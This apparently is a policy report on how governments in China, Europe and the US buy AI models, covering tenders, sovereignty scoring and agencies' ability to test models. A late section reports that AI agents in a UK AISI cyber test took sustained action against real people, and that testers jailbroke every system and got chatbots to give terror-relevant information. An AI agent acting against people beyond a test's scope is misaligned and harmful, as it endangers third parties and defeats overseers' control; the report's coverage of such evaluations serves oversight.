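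The secrecy rules are about data security. Staff must not enter state secrets, internal work secrets or sensitive information into an unclassified model, and offices must install safeguards to prevent this. Other duties are at least partly political. Offices must decide which questions the model should refuse, deal quickly with "sensitive content", and draw on the news media's experience of content review when they approve training data.

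The guidelines also reduce the number of offices that choose a model. Provinces may set up models centrally and offer them to the governments below. Prefectures, the next level down, must follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them, and should not build their own.

This could improve purchasing, because a province can afford specialists that a county can't. It also weakens one part of market pressure. A county clerk may be the first to notice that the model gets a benefit rule wrong, but the county can't easily switch suppliers and has to persuade the province instead.

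### What offices have been buying

Several recent tenders follow this shared approach. Shanghai Big Data Center's *上海市政务智能应用建设项目* (2026) offers up to 66 million yuan for assistants and knowledge bases that departments can share, running on one city-wide set of models. The Guangxi Information Center (2026) budgeted 72 million yuan for AI computing power and storage on its regional government cloud. *普陀区政务大模型综合管理服务平台建设项目（软件）更正文件* describes a platform meant to serve every department in Shanghai's Putuo district, which will include sensitive-word detection and model evaluation tools.

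Not all government offices share models. The Shanghai Medical Insurance Center budgeted 11.3 million yuan for its *上海医保经办服务人工智能应用子系统建设项目*, which includes its own set of models. The center wants AI to spot unusual patterns in patients' use of medical care and to help staff review reimbursement claims.

Shanghai's 12345 hotline, which takes residents' questions and complaints, shows how quickly a trial can grow. In 2024, four operators used a model that drafts case records, and 80 were due to use it from 2025. The requirements for 2026, *上海12345市民服务热线2026年数据分析及大模型技术支撑服务项目*, call for AI tools at 400 operators' desks. The Shanghai Petitions Office's tender for the previous year, *上海12345市民服务热线数据分析及大模型技术支撑服务项目* (2025), had a budget of 11.3 million yuan, which also covered data analysis and computing power. *政务智能体发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology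 with Peking University, describes a similar move from trials to wide use across Chinese government.

These tenders come mostly from one rich city, so they can't show what China as a whole spends. Offices also write them before choosing a winner, so the budgets don't show which companies got the money. But the tenders do show who may compete. Shanghai reserved its 66 million yuan project for small and medium-sized companies, and its Qingpu district did the same in Qingpu Government Service Center's *青浦区政务智能应用建设项目* (2026). Developers the size of Alibaba can't bid directly for such contracts, although the winner may still use their models.

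### How one district scored its bids

The tender from Shanghai's Minhang district, Minhang Big Data Center's *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目* (2026), shows how a buyer can weigh price, security and content control. The district budgeted 18.5 million yuan, less than $3 million, for a shared platform. It asked for servers, software to manage several models, and nine assistants for jobs such as drafting official documents, writing up minutes and explaining policies to businesses. Evaluators would award 100 points:

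| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Meeting 12 marked requirements | 24 |
| Project team | 15 |
| Price | 10 |
| Design plan, including 1 point for the safety module | 10 |
| Research record and ratings of the management software and its maker | 10 |
| Proof that the AI chips run five named models | 6 |
| Proof that the management software runs the same models | 6 |
| Training for staff | 6 |
| Support and emergency plan | 6 |
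| Bidder's past projects | 5 |
| Schedule | 2 |

None of the 12 marked requirements concerns how a model behaves. One limits the main servers to eight rack units in height, and another limits their power draw to eight kilowatts. Each is worth two points, twice as much as the whole safety module.

Price also counts for little, so the single safety point can offset a higher price. By the arithmetic used earlier, if bids are otherwise equal, a one-point lead lets a bidder charge up to 1/(10 − 1), or about 11%, more than the cheapest rival. But evaluators award that point for the bidder's plan for the safety module. A bidder can't earn it by offering a more honest model, because the district has already named the models it wants.

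The tender also requires bidders to justify any price below a 50% threshold, and evaluators must reject the bid if the explanation is inadequate. A vendor that offered its model for $1, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the United States, would have had to justify its price.

Content control matters much more after the award, as a contract term. The winner must build a filter that sorts users' requests into categories such as crime, pornography and "bad values". Several categories are political, including attacks on the political system, and two cover requests related to Xi Jinping, one of them marked high-risk. For each category, the district can let the model answer, substitute a standard reply or block the response. For questions about national leaders, territorial sovereignty and ethnic conflict, the filter can replace the model's answer with its own.

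The winner must also provide a testing tool that writes questions for the five groups of risks in the TC260 list, including questions meant to trick the model. Minhang Big Data Center could then test its models itself, which many US agencies struggle to do. But the tool would mostly measure what the regulator already measures, and the tender sets no minimum accuracy for the assistant that explains policies to businesses. The contractor receives one of its payments, 10% of the price, only after the safety module and three other parts have passed inspection.

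The tender's qualification checks and scoring rules don't require proof of filing. The district may have thought this unnecessary because all the models it named come from well-known Chinese developers. But the filing condition can't affect purchases much if offices leave it out of their tenders.

Other buyers have asked for accuracy without setting a required level. Pudong Development and Reform Commission's *关于浦东涉企政策大模型项目工程可行性研究报告（代项目建议书）及投资概算的批复* (2024) approved a model that gives businesses policy advice, but directed the buyer to make the model's answers more accurate and reduce invented ones. The 12345 hotline asks for answers that are "compliant and accurate", keeps the computing on the government cloud and requires defenses against attacks. It leaves the contractor to propose the performance measures, much as the EU's template leaves the buyer to fill in the accuracy level.

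### Chinese chips and open models

Minhang is much stricter about where its hardware comes from. It bars imported products, and each AI server must contain at least eight Chinese-made AI chips. Any bid that doesn't meet this requirement is invalid. The software that manages computing power should also work with three Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B.

The tender cites a 2025 national rule that favors domestic goods when foreign ones can compete. Evaluators take 20% off the price of a domestic product before they compare bids, so a Chinese product offered at 100 is treated as 80 and scores better than a foreign one offered at 90. A bidder that mixes products gets the discount on its whole price if domestic ones make up at least 80% of the cost. The rule covers goods, including those supplied as part of a service, so it applies more clearly to servers than to access to a model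 over the internet.

The models themselves face a looser test of origin. Minhang named two models from DeepSeek, two from Baidu and one from Alibaba. DeepSeek made one of its two by further training Llama, a model from the US company Meta, on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 model. TC260's 2024 document required companies that build on someone else's model to choose one that its developer had filed. Geopolitechs reported that the draft national standard dropped this requirement, which let Chinese companies build services on Llama. The final version did not restore the requirement.

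All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This helps explain why Minhang's money goes to servers, software and staff. It also affects who loses money when a model behaves badly. If R1 invents a policy, the district can withhold payment from its contractor. The contractor could then switch to Alibaba's model fairly easily, because the platform has to run both. But DeepSeek would lose no license fee, because it gives R1 away.

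## What does digital sovereignty change in European purchases?

Minhang's tender requires Chinese-made chips. European governments also want to rely less on foreign technology. They call this aim digital sovereignty, meaning a state's legal and practical control over the technology and data it relies on. In *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint announcement published by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), French civil service minister David Amiel said that more than 80% of "the digital tools we rely on" were designed, operated or controlled outside Europe.

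Officials use the word for several different worries, and a purchase can settle one of them while leaving the others as they were.

### What buyers mean by sovereignty

One worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from a US company even if the company stores it in another country. A ministry that rents servers in Frankfurt from an American company is therefore still exposed to such demands. It is safer with a host subject only to European law, whichever model runs there.

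Governments also fear losing access to models. A foreign government could order a vendor to stop serving them, or the vendor could withdraw for its own reasons. *KI-Abschaltung entlarvt Europas digitale Verwundbarkeit*, an October 2026 article in the German trade magazine *manage it*, urged companies to check how well they would cope with such a loss, citing a forced shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

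Dependence on one supplier is a separate problem from dependence on foreign suppliers, because an agency locked in to a French vendor faces the same kind of switching costs as one locked in to an American vendor. Support for local industry is also a separate goal, because a government may want public money to pay for jobs and research at home even if a foreign product would serve it just as well.

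Some buyers want control over a model's values and language. Training affects how a model describes disputed history, which sources it relies on and how well it writes official German or Luxembourgish.

| Worry | Model from a European developer | European hosting | Open-weight model on the state's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign legal access to data | No help if it runs on a foreign company's cloud | Solved if no foreign company controls the host | Solved |
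| Losing access | Reduced, since foreign governments have less power over the developer | Reduced, but the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it | Solved for the version the state holds |
| Dependence on one supplier | No help | No help | Reduced, since other companies can host or adapt the model |
| Local industry | Solved | Solved for cloud companies | Depends on who builds and runs it |
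| Values and language | May help | No help | Reduced, since the state can retrain the model |

A city could, for example, run Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model on a French cloud. Alibaba would not see the city's data and could not take the model away. But the model would still carry the effects of whatever training Alibaba did to pass China's filing tests, unless the city managed to train them out. If the city instead ran a French model on an American company's cloud, it would support a French developer and perhaps get better output in French, but American authorities might still be able to demand its data.

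### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) turns most of these worries into purchasing criteria for a tender to supply cloud services to the EU's own institutions. Bidders answer a questionnaire and supply evidence, which officials may supplement with public information. Officials then use the answers in two ways.

First, they give the bidder a level for each of eight objectives. The Commission calls these Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels, or SEAL:

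- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce in practice
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreign parties in important ways
- SEAL-3: EU companies have meaningful influence, and foreign control is marginal
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

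The tender sets a minimum level for each objective, and the Commission rejects any bid that falls below one of them. Officials also use the same questions to calculate a sovereignty score out of 100, which counts towards the bid's quality score. They divide the points a bidder earned on each objective by the maximum available, multiply by that objective's weight, and add up the results. Supply chain has a weight of 20%, so if its questions are worth 30 points and a bidder earns 18, the bidder gets 12 points towards its sovereignty score.

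The table below applies the formula to two hypothetical bidders. Both are European companies, but Provider A runs its own software and Provider B runs American software. The weights are the Commission's, and the percentages are invented.

| Objective | What it covers | Weight | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, financing and jobs in the EU | 15% | 90% | 60% |
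| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Data and AI | Control of data, and where AI models come from | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Operational | Ability to run the service without foreign vendors | 15% | 80% | 60% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Technology | Open standards, open licenses and documentation | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, audits and EU-based security teams | 10% | 90% | 90% |
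| Environment | Energy, emissions and reuse of equipment | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| **Sovereignty score** | | **100%** | **78.5** | **56** |

Provider A leads by 22.5 points on sovereignty, but the effect on the overall result depends on how much sovereignty counts towards the total score. If it made up a fifth of all the points, for instance, the lead would be worth 4.5 points out of 100, which Provider B could make up with a lower price or a better service.

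A bidder that earned 20% on the legal objective and full marks on everything else would score 92, but the Commission would still reject it if the minimum was SEAL-2 and its legal position reached only SEAL-1.

The formula gives little weight to a model's nationality. The Commission considers how far AI models are developed, trained, hosted and governed under EU control, but this is one of several factors within an objective that carries only 10% of the weight. Suppose Provider A replaced a French model with an American one and its data and AI score fell from 80% to 40%. It would lose four points and still lead by 18.5, provided it still met the minimum level. The formula therefore favours European cloud companies much more than European model developers.

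### Who won the 2026 cloud tender

The Commission awarded the contracts in April 2026. They are worth €180 million in total, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), and officials based the sovereignty score on 48 criteria. There were four winners:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud
- STACKIT, which belongs to Germany's Schwarz Group
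- Scaleway, which belongs to France's Iliad Group
- a group led by Belgium's Proximus that uses services from S3NS, Clarence and Mistral, the French AI developer.

The European Commission chose several providers partly to avoid lock-in. It set SEAL-2 as the minimum sovereignty level. The Proximus group reached that level, and the other three winners reached SEAL-3.

The Proximus group's service uses Google Cloud technology through S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French company Thales. Only EU companies operate the service. The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum sovereignty level if it is run under a strict framework. The Commission gets Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, through the Proximus group, which has the lowest sovereignty level of the winning groups.

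This result is understandable. Google's software may be good, and a European operator can keep Google's staff away from the data, but the group could still be in trouble if Google stopped sending updates. The Commission defines a SEAL-2 service as one that keeps "material non-EU dependencies".

The Commission overstates how well the other winners are protected from foreign disruption. Its award announcement calls SEAL-3 services "immune" from supply chain disruption by parties outside the EU, but its framework defines SEAL-3 as leaving those parties with marginal control. Only SEAL-4, which requires a European supply chain from chips to software, rules out critical foreign dependencies, and none of the winners reached it.

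The tender also compared cloud services rather than models. The Commission says the winners had to show reliable technology, managed services, good tools for developers and strong security. A department that later uses Mistral through the Proximus contract will get the model as part of a cloud service, and may not have a comparison with rival models to rely on.

### Contracts and promises for models

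The most ambitious European plan to buy a model has not led to a binding agreement. In November 2025, France and Germany announced that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP, the German business software company. The plan included AI in government finance software, automatic sorting and checking of invoices, assistants for officials, and tools to help citizens check their eligibility for services and fill in forms. It also included joint laboratories and training. The four parties promised a binding framework agreement by mid-2026, with the first uses to follow between 2026 and 2030.

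The deadline passed without a signature, and in October 2026 *Die Welt* reported that the German government had pulled out of the project. According to 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese account of the German coverage, a government spokesperson said the government had no current plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project independently. Days later the digital ministry denied any withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026).

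These statements are easier to reconcile now that the government has described what it signed. In an answer that Deutscher Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) summarized on December 3, the government said it had no binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP, only a letter of intent from November 2025 to explore closer cooperation. Germany therefore had no purchase to cancel, and its cooperation could continue "unchanged" at no cost.

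Neither the government nor Mistral explained the delay. 环球网 reports two theories from the European press. One is that Mistral faces more competition, since the German developer Aleph Alpha has merged with Canada's Cohere, which gives German public bodies another supplier that advertises sovereign AI. The other is doubt about Mistral's performance. Christian Kroll, who runs the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said his company was leaving Mistral only a few months after switching from OpenAI, because the models available to it were a year behind the competition. Ecosia was turning to open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Qwen and Kimi. Mistral then released a new model, Large 4, which did well on some tasks but trailed the best American and Chinese models overall.

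Ecosia, a private customer, noticed a weakness and left within months, as supporters of market pressure say customers will. The weakness was a lack of ability, however, rather than unsafe behavior. A government that has made a model a symbol of European independence would find it harder to leave so quickly, because officials would also have to explain why they were abandoning the policy.

Germany has made firmer commitments to infrastructure. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the digital ministry awarded contracts for a federal AI cloud to T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, and the IT company SVA. The ministry received six bids for the contracts, which are worth up to €249.6 million over up to four years. The cloud will provide AI chips and the tools to build and run applications, so it can support several models. STACKIT, one of the winners of the Commission's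 tender, says it supplies the infrastructure for SVA's part.

France is giving Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, to some of its civil servants. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) says that a minister announced a partnership to equip 10,000 of them, with the goal of eventually making the chatbot available to all 5.7 million public servants. The first group is less than 0.2% of that total, and the vendor has good reason to advertise the larger goal.

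Luxembourg's agreement covers more of the worries in the table. The Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) promises AI hosted on site, with sensitive data "under the exclusive control of the State". Mistral will also open offices in the country and help create skilled jobs, and the partners plan research on trusted and explainable AI. Even with on-site hosting, Luxembourg could become dependent on Mistral, and the announcement doesn't mention what leaving would cost.

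The European Space Agency (ESA), which is not part of the EU, is at an earlier stage. It signed a letter of intent with Mistral in September 2026. According to ESA (2026), the two will explore uses such as engineering and analysing satellite data, as well as ways to run the AI on European infrastructure. ESA already has a Mistral-related assistant for its engineers, called Orbit.

Some German public projects can still buy from American suppliers. GovTech Platforms, a company owned by the association GovTech Deutschland, signed a contract worth up to €250 million with the IT company Bechtle in April 2026. Projects such as the health platform MEDI:CUS can use it to order from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from STACKIT, Deutsche Telekom and other European clouds. Cornelißen stresses that the contract provides a portal for ordering cloud services rather than an AI service. Still, projects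 can weigh sovereignty against their other needs instead of excluding every American company at the start. The digital ministry, which awarded the sovereign AI cloud, is a member of the association, although the government says federal employees play no part in the company's contract awards.

It is also getting harder to say which suppliers are European. South Korea's Samsung led the funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. The Commission's framework scores bidders on their reliance on EU financing and their protection against a change of control, so an investment like this could lower Mistral's score by a few points, even though leading a round doesn't give Samsung control of the company.

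### Preference in law

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, to write digital sovereignty into law. The act is meant to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. The proposal was still going through the legislative process on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) last updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), so it does not yet bind any buyer.

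Title IV, the most relevant part, covers cloud services used by public bodies in member states and by EU institutions. It sets out four assurance levels and rules on risk assessment and purchasing. It resembles the Commission's own tender and, like that tender, would affect the choice of model mainly through the choice of cloud.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called it discriminatory the day it came out and warned that it could split up the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The research service notes that several European organizations support it, while most of those worried about access to the EU market are from outside the EU.

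In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) think the proposal is "likely to preserve the status quo" rather than help open European technology grow. In their view, the Commission presents dependence on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but then regulates it as an information security risk. If they are right, a foreign provider that can show good security might keep most of its public customers.

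Political support for buying European also seems weaker than it was. 环球网 cites *Politico*'s finding that European politicians and technology executives had recently shifted their attention from building leading models to using AI, whoever made it. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, has said that complete autonomy in digital services is not feasible for now. But France and Germany have agreed on common criteria for judging sovereignty and want the EU to adopt them. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) also describes a push in November to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

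The United States has tried a blunter preference for domestic AI. OMB's purchasing memorandum directs agencies to make the most of AI developed and produced in America, and GSA's March 2026 draft clause went further and would have banned foreign AI components. Read broadly, the ban could have excluded an American company's product because it contained a French or Chinese open-weight model. GSA later narrowed it. An agency can have good reason to ask where a model comes from, since a foreign government may have influenced its training. The question about foreign governments in OMB's neutrality guidance addresses that concern more directly than a blanket ban, which excludes well-behaved foreign models along with manipulated ones.

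### Does sovereignty compete with safety?

Sovereignty requirements can lead governments to buy less safe models by limiting which ones they can choose from. Suppose an office tests five models on questions about benefits. The best model answers 2% of them wrongly, and the best European model answers 4% wrongly. If the office gives 100,000 answers a year, a rule that it must buy European would raise the number of wrong answers from 2,000 to at least 4,000.

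As with lock-in, the vendor of the model with the 4% error rate would have little to fear if it let the model get worse, because the only permitted alternative makes more than twice as many mistakes. If the best model were European, the rule would not exclude a better one at first, but the vendor would still face less competition.

Minimum sovereignty levels for hosting restrict the choice of models less, because an office can run many different models on the same European cloud. They still exclude any closed model whose developer won't allow it to run there.

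European buyers have published few conditions on how the models they buy should behave. None of the factors in the Commission's framework covers whether a model is honest, what it refuses to do or whether it stays within its instructions. The closest is the ability to audit how an AI model is used, which the Commission lists among its factors on access to data. Energy use and other environmental qualities account for 5% of the score. Leaving out model behaviour is understandable in a tender for cloud services, but other public bodies may copy the framework when they buy AI, as the Commission has encouraged them to do.

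The French and German governments promised "explainability, auditability and traceability" in their plan with Mistral and SAP. These could help officials work out why a system made a mistake, but they don't limit how often it makes one.

It is unclear whether Europe has given up any safety by choosing Mistral. The Commission's announcement of its award, the French-German plan and Luxembourg's announcement give no test results for honesty or refusals, and none of them compares Mistral's safety documents with those of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The doubts that Ecosia and others raised are about capability. A less capable model will probably make more mistakes in office work, but it may also be less useful to someone planning an attack, so a general ranking doesn't show which model is safer.

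American origin doesn't guarantee good documentation either; xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. A government would learn more by comparing the documents each developer publishes and asking each model the same few hundred questions about the country's rules, in the country's language. A European model might do better or worse on such a test than on an English-language ranking. If it did worse, the government would at least know how much performance it was giving up for sovereignty.

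### Can a state make a model safer by holding it?

A state that runs a model on its own servers can do several things that a customer of a closed online service usually can't, which gives supporters of sovereign AI a good reply to the charge that it neglects safety.

Most usefully, digital sovereignty can let a government keep using the model version it tested. A vendor can update an online model at any time, so a test from March may not describe the model that answers claimants in June. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, but the vendor decides when to retire it. If the state holds the weights, its own officials decide when to replace the model. They can repeat the tests on a new version first, and go back to the old one if the results are worse.

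Holding the weights also makes inspection easier. Officials can ask millions of test questions without revealing them to the vendor. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and retrain it to remove a fault. After a serious mistake, investigators can run the same version with the same instructions and try to reproduce what went wrong.

These advantages come from control over the weights and the hosting, not from the developer's nationality. A European state could get most of them by downloading an American or Chinese open-weight model. It might get few of them from a European vendor that installs a closed model on government servers but forbids the customer to examine or change it. Officials who want to inspect a model therefore need contract terms that allow it.

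A government that holds a model's weights also takes on new duties. If the developer normally blocks dangerous requests with separate filters, the government may have to build its own. A frozen model keeps its faults and may miss improvements that the vendor's other customers receive. The weights don't show what data the developer trained the model on, and even specialists struggle to predict its behavior from them.

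The main limit is expertise, which Germany is trying to build. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government said in October that it was expanding its ability to analyze and evaluate advanced models independently, and that AI safety needed more research. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two countries had agreed in July that their national AI safety institutes, France's INESIA and Germany's newly created DE-AISI, would work together. If the institutes tested the models that ministries were considering buying, smaller public bodies could use the results without hiring their own specialists.

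Luxembourg hosts Mistral's model on site, so it is well placed to try freezing a version or testing one before it goes into use. So far its government has presented the arrangement as a way to protect data and has not announced any plan for freezing or testing.

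## Can agencies tell how the models they buy behave?

Luxembourg's Mistral model runs on the state's own premises, but most civilian buyers reach their model over the internet and can judge it only by its answers. That can be enough for everyday office work. An agency can find out whether a model invents benefit rules without seeing its weights, but it has to ask the model many questions and know the right answers.

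### What judging a model takes

Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. To find out how the chatbot behaves, the office has to do five things:

1. Define failure for its own use. A wrong deadline may cost a claimant a month's money, while a clumsy sentence costs nothing. The office also has to decide how to count refusals, because a chatbot that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer.
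2. Build test cases. Old questions from the office's files make good ones, once someone has removed the names and someone who knows the rules has written the correct answers. Some should be awkward, such as a claimant who leaves out a key fact or tries to talk the chatbot into approving a claim.
3. Run the tests on the system that claimants will actually use, with the same model version, instructions, filters and reference documents. A good model that relies on last year's rulebook will give last year's answers.
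4. Repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model or the office changes anything around it.
5. Check a sample of real answers, because claimants will ask things that nobody thought to test.

A small office could do much of this with a spreadsheet. The harder part is finding people who understand both the benefit rules and how language models go wrong, and giving them time to do the work.

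### Where agencies stand

Officials at all five US agencies that GAO examined said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Agencies need these experts to define requirements and judge proposals, and later to set performance measures and check the vendor's work.

The shortage affects even technical agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency bought AI to flag unusual activity on networks. Its officials relied on experts to oversee the vendor but had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and parts of the purchase ran late. Less technical agencies, such as housing regulators, will probably struggle to find these experts too.

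All five agencies also had difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation. FEMA could not require tests of its planning tool after the award, and it had failed to obtain the right to share its damage-assessment tool's output with state and other federal partners. Officials regretted being unable to share the output because the partners needed it for disaster recovery. Sharing it could also have allowed people who knew the damaged areas to catch the tool's mistakes.

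GAO's evidence is somewhat dated. It read contracts that agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, before the $1 offers and OMB's current rules, and many of the systems were not chatbots. Some agencies also test better than these cases suggest. VA, for instance, must have compared its tool for detecting suicidal thinking with existing ones to conclude that its tool wasn't worth the money.

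State and local governments seem less able to tell how the models they buy behave. The Federation of American Scientists writes that standard state purchasing typically lacks a way to assess an algorithm's risks, and that agencies may not ask about bias testing or how a model reaches its decisions. It recommends the approach of San José and Colorado, which examine riskier purchases more closely. That seems sensible for a government with few experts, who can then spend their time on software that screens claims rather than software that takes meeting notes. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities often have little leverage over their vendors, so a city that finds a fault may not be able to get it fixed.

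Outsiders can do little of this checking for an agency, partly because they often don't know which model it uses. In March 2026, Hickok found that the main US government website did not list which models or versions OpenAI and xAI were supplying. A researcher who found a serious fault in one version of Grok could not tell from the website whether any agency was using that version.

### Who in government can test models?

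A few specialist bodies have the skills that ordinary agencies lack. One of the services most closely tied to purchasing is USAi, a platform that GSA offers to federal agencies as an "evaluation suite". GSA also advises agencies to try products in testbeds or pilots before a large purchase, starting with a small group of users and measuring the results.

This is good advice, but agencies don't have to follow it. The platform also can't supply the benefits office's definition of failure or its correct answers, and the platform fee may discourage the agencies that most need help.

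According to GAO, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, intends to work with agencies and companies on security evaluations of AI systems. It also intends to develop methods that others can use for their own evaluations. Those methods could help buyers, but CAISI's own evaluations concern vulnerabilities and threats, so a model could do well on them and still get a benefit rule wrong.

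The UK has a larger public record of testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report's subjects include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The institute also looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways to get around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

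A department choosing between two vendors would want to know which company's protection was weaker. But the institute presents aggregated results to illustrate general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and the government says the report isn't meant to make policy recommendations. The institute may have good reason for this, since developers give it models before release and might be less willing to if it published a ranking for buyers. It could still share results confidentially with the departments that buy models, though neither announcement describes such an arrangement.

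GAO has also tested models itself. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four chatbots gave GAO information that the agency said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. GSA offers all four to federal agencies. If GSA had required models to pass this test, it would have had to exclude all four, so a buyer that wanted to use the result would need to score how badly each model failed.

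The test came after agencies had bought the models, as audits normally do. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO plans to do more of this work under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032. An audit can embarrass an agency into testing its models, but it usually comes too late to affect which vendor the agency chose.

Specialists also run some necessary tests that an ordinary ministry, such as a benefits office, doesn't need to run and shouldn't attempt. Only a few public bodies can run them. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test in which they had internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused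 its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began watching tests as they ran. By October, it was ready to resume most of its testing.

### The right to test and the seven-day notice

An agency can test a model itself under GSA's AI clause, which allows "automated assessments", as Will reports. In these, a program sends the model a batch of prompts, collects the answers and scores them, often with the help of a second model. The June draft let the government do this without warning, according to Jenner & Block.

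The clause covers more products than OMB's purchasing memorandum does. It applies to documents and productivity tools if a language model is an important part of them and handles government data. An agency could therefore test the assistant inside its word processor. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

The clause gives the government a right to test models but makes no office responsible for testing them, so it is unclear who would run the tests. A contracting officer can enforce the contract but usually has no reason to know how to test a language model, and the caseworkers who know the right answers can't suspend the vendor. GSA could run shared tests on the models it sells and pass the results to its customers, which would probably be the cheapest solution. The clause has been in force only since October 19, and no agency appears to have announced a test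 or a suspension under it.

The seven-day notice covers material updates that increase bias, degrade performance, or weaken the guardrails or the model's truthfulness. The contractor has only 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The week's delay is a minor problem. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 4%. It would give about 38 extra wrong answers in a week, compared with 2,000 in a year if nobody reports the change.

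A vendor may not report that a new version is worse at benefit rules because it never tested for them and didn't notice. The vendor may also be a reseller that learns about an update when its customers do. Even a vendor that knows about a decline has to judge whether it is "material", and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't. The duty to report changes also wouldn't cover a fault that the model had from the start, or a new jailbreak that works on an unchanged model.

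The notice would be most useful to an agency that has already done the first three jobs on the list. It could rerun its test cases the same day, compare the new scores with the old ones, and suspend the model if they had dropped too far. The clause would help, because the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. An agency without test cases would have to either accept the vendor's assurance that the change is harmless or suspend the model without being able to justify that to its staff.

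### What a clean test proves

Even an agency that tests carefully can learn only so much from a few hundred questions. Suppose a model fails at a fixed rate *p*, and the office draws its *n* test questions at random from the kind that claimants really ask. The chance that the model gets through all of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates the answer is very close to

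*p* = 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, an agency that tests a model 300 times without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. It can't rule out a rate just under that, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million queries.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
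| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The actual rate may be far lower than the bound. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Someone also has to check the answers. At two minutes each, 300 answers take ten hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. That is a lot of staff time for a contract worth about $1 million, the median among more than 600 state AI contracts in a 2023 dataset that the Federation of American Scientists analyzed. A second model can grade the answers much faster, but then the office has to check how often that model is wrong.

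Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the use. Few people would mind correcting one meeting summary in a hundred. The benefits chatbot should be compared with the staff who used to answer the questions, since they also made mistakes. An office that has never measured its staff's error rate can't tell whether the chatbot is better or worse.

Comparing two models takes fewer questions than showing that a failure is very rare. Suppose two models have error rates of 2% and 4%, and one model's mistakes don't depend on the other's. On 300 questions they would make about six and 12 mistakes on average, and the worse model would do at least as well as the better one by chance in about 9% of trials. With 1,000 questions, that would happen in less than 1% of trials. A buyer that only wants to choose the more accurate of two bids can therefore get a useful answer in a few days, which makes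 the scarcity of such tests harder to excuse.

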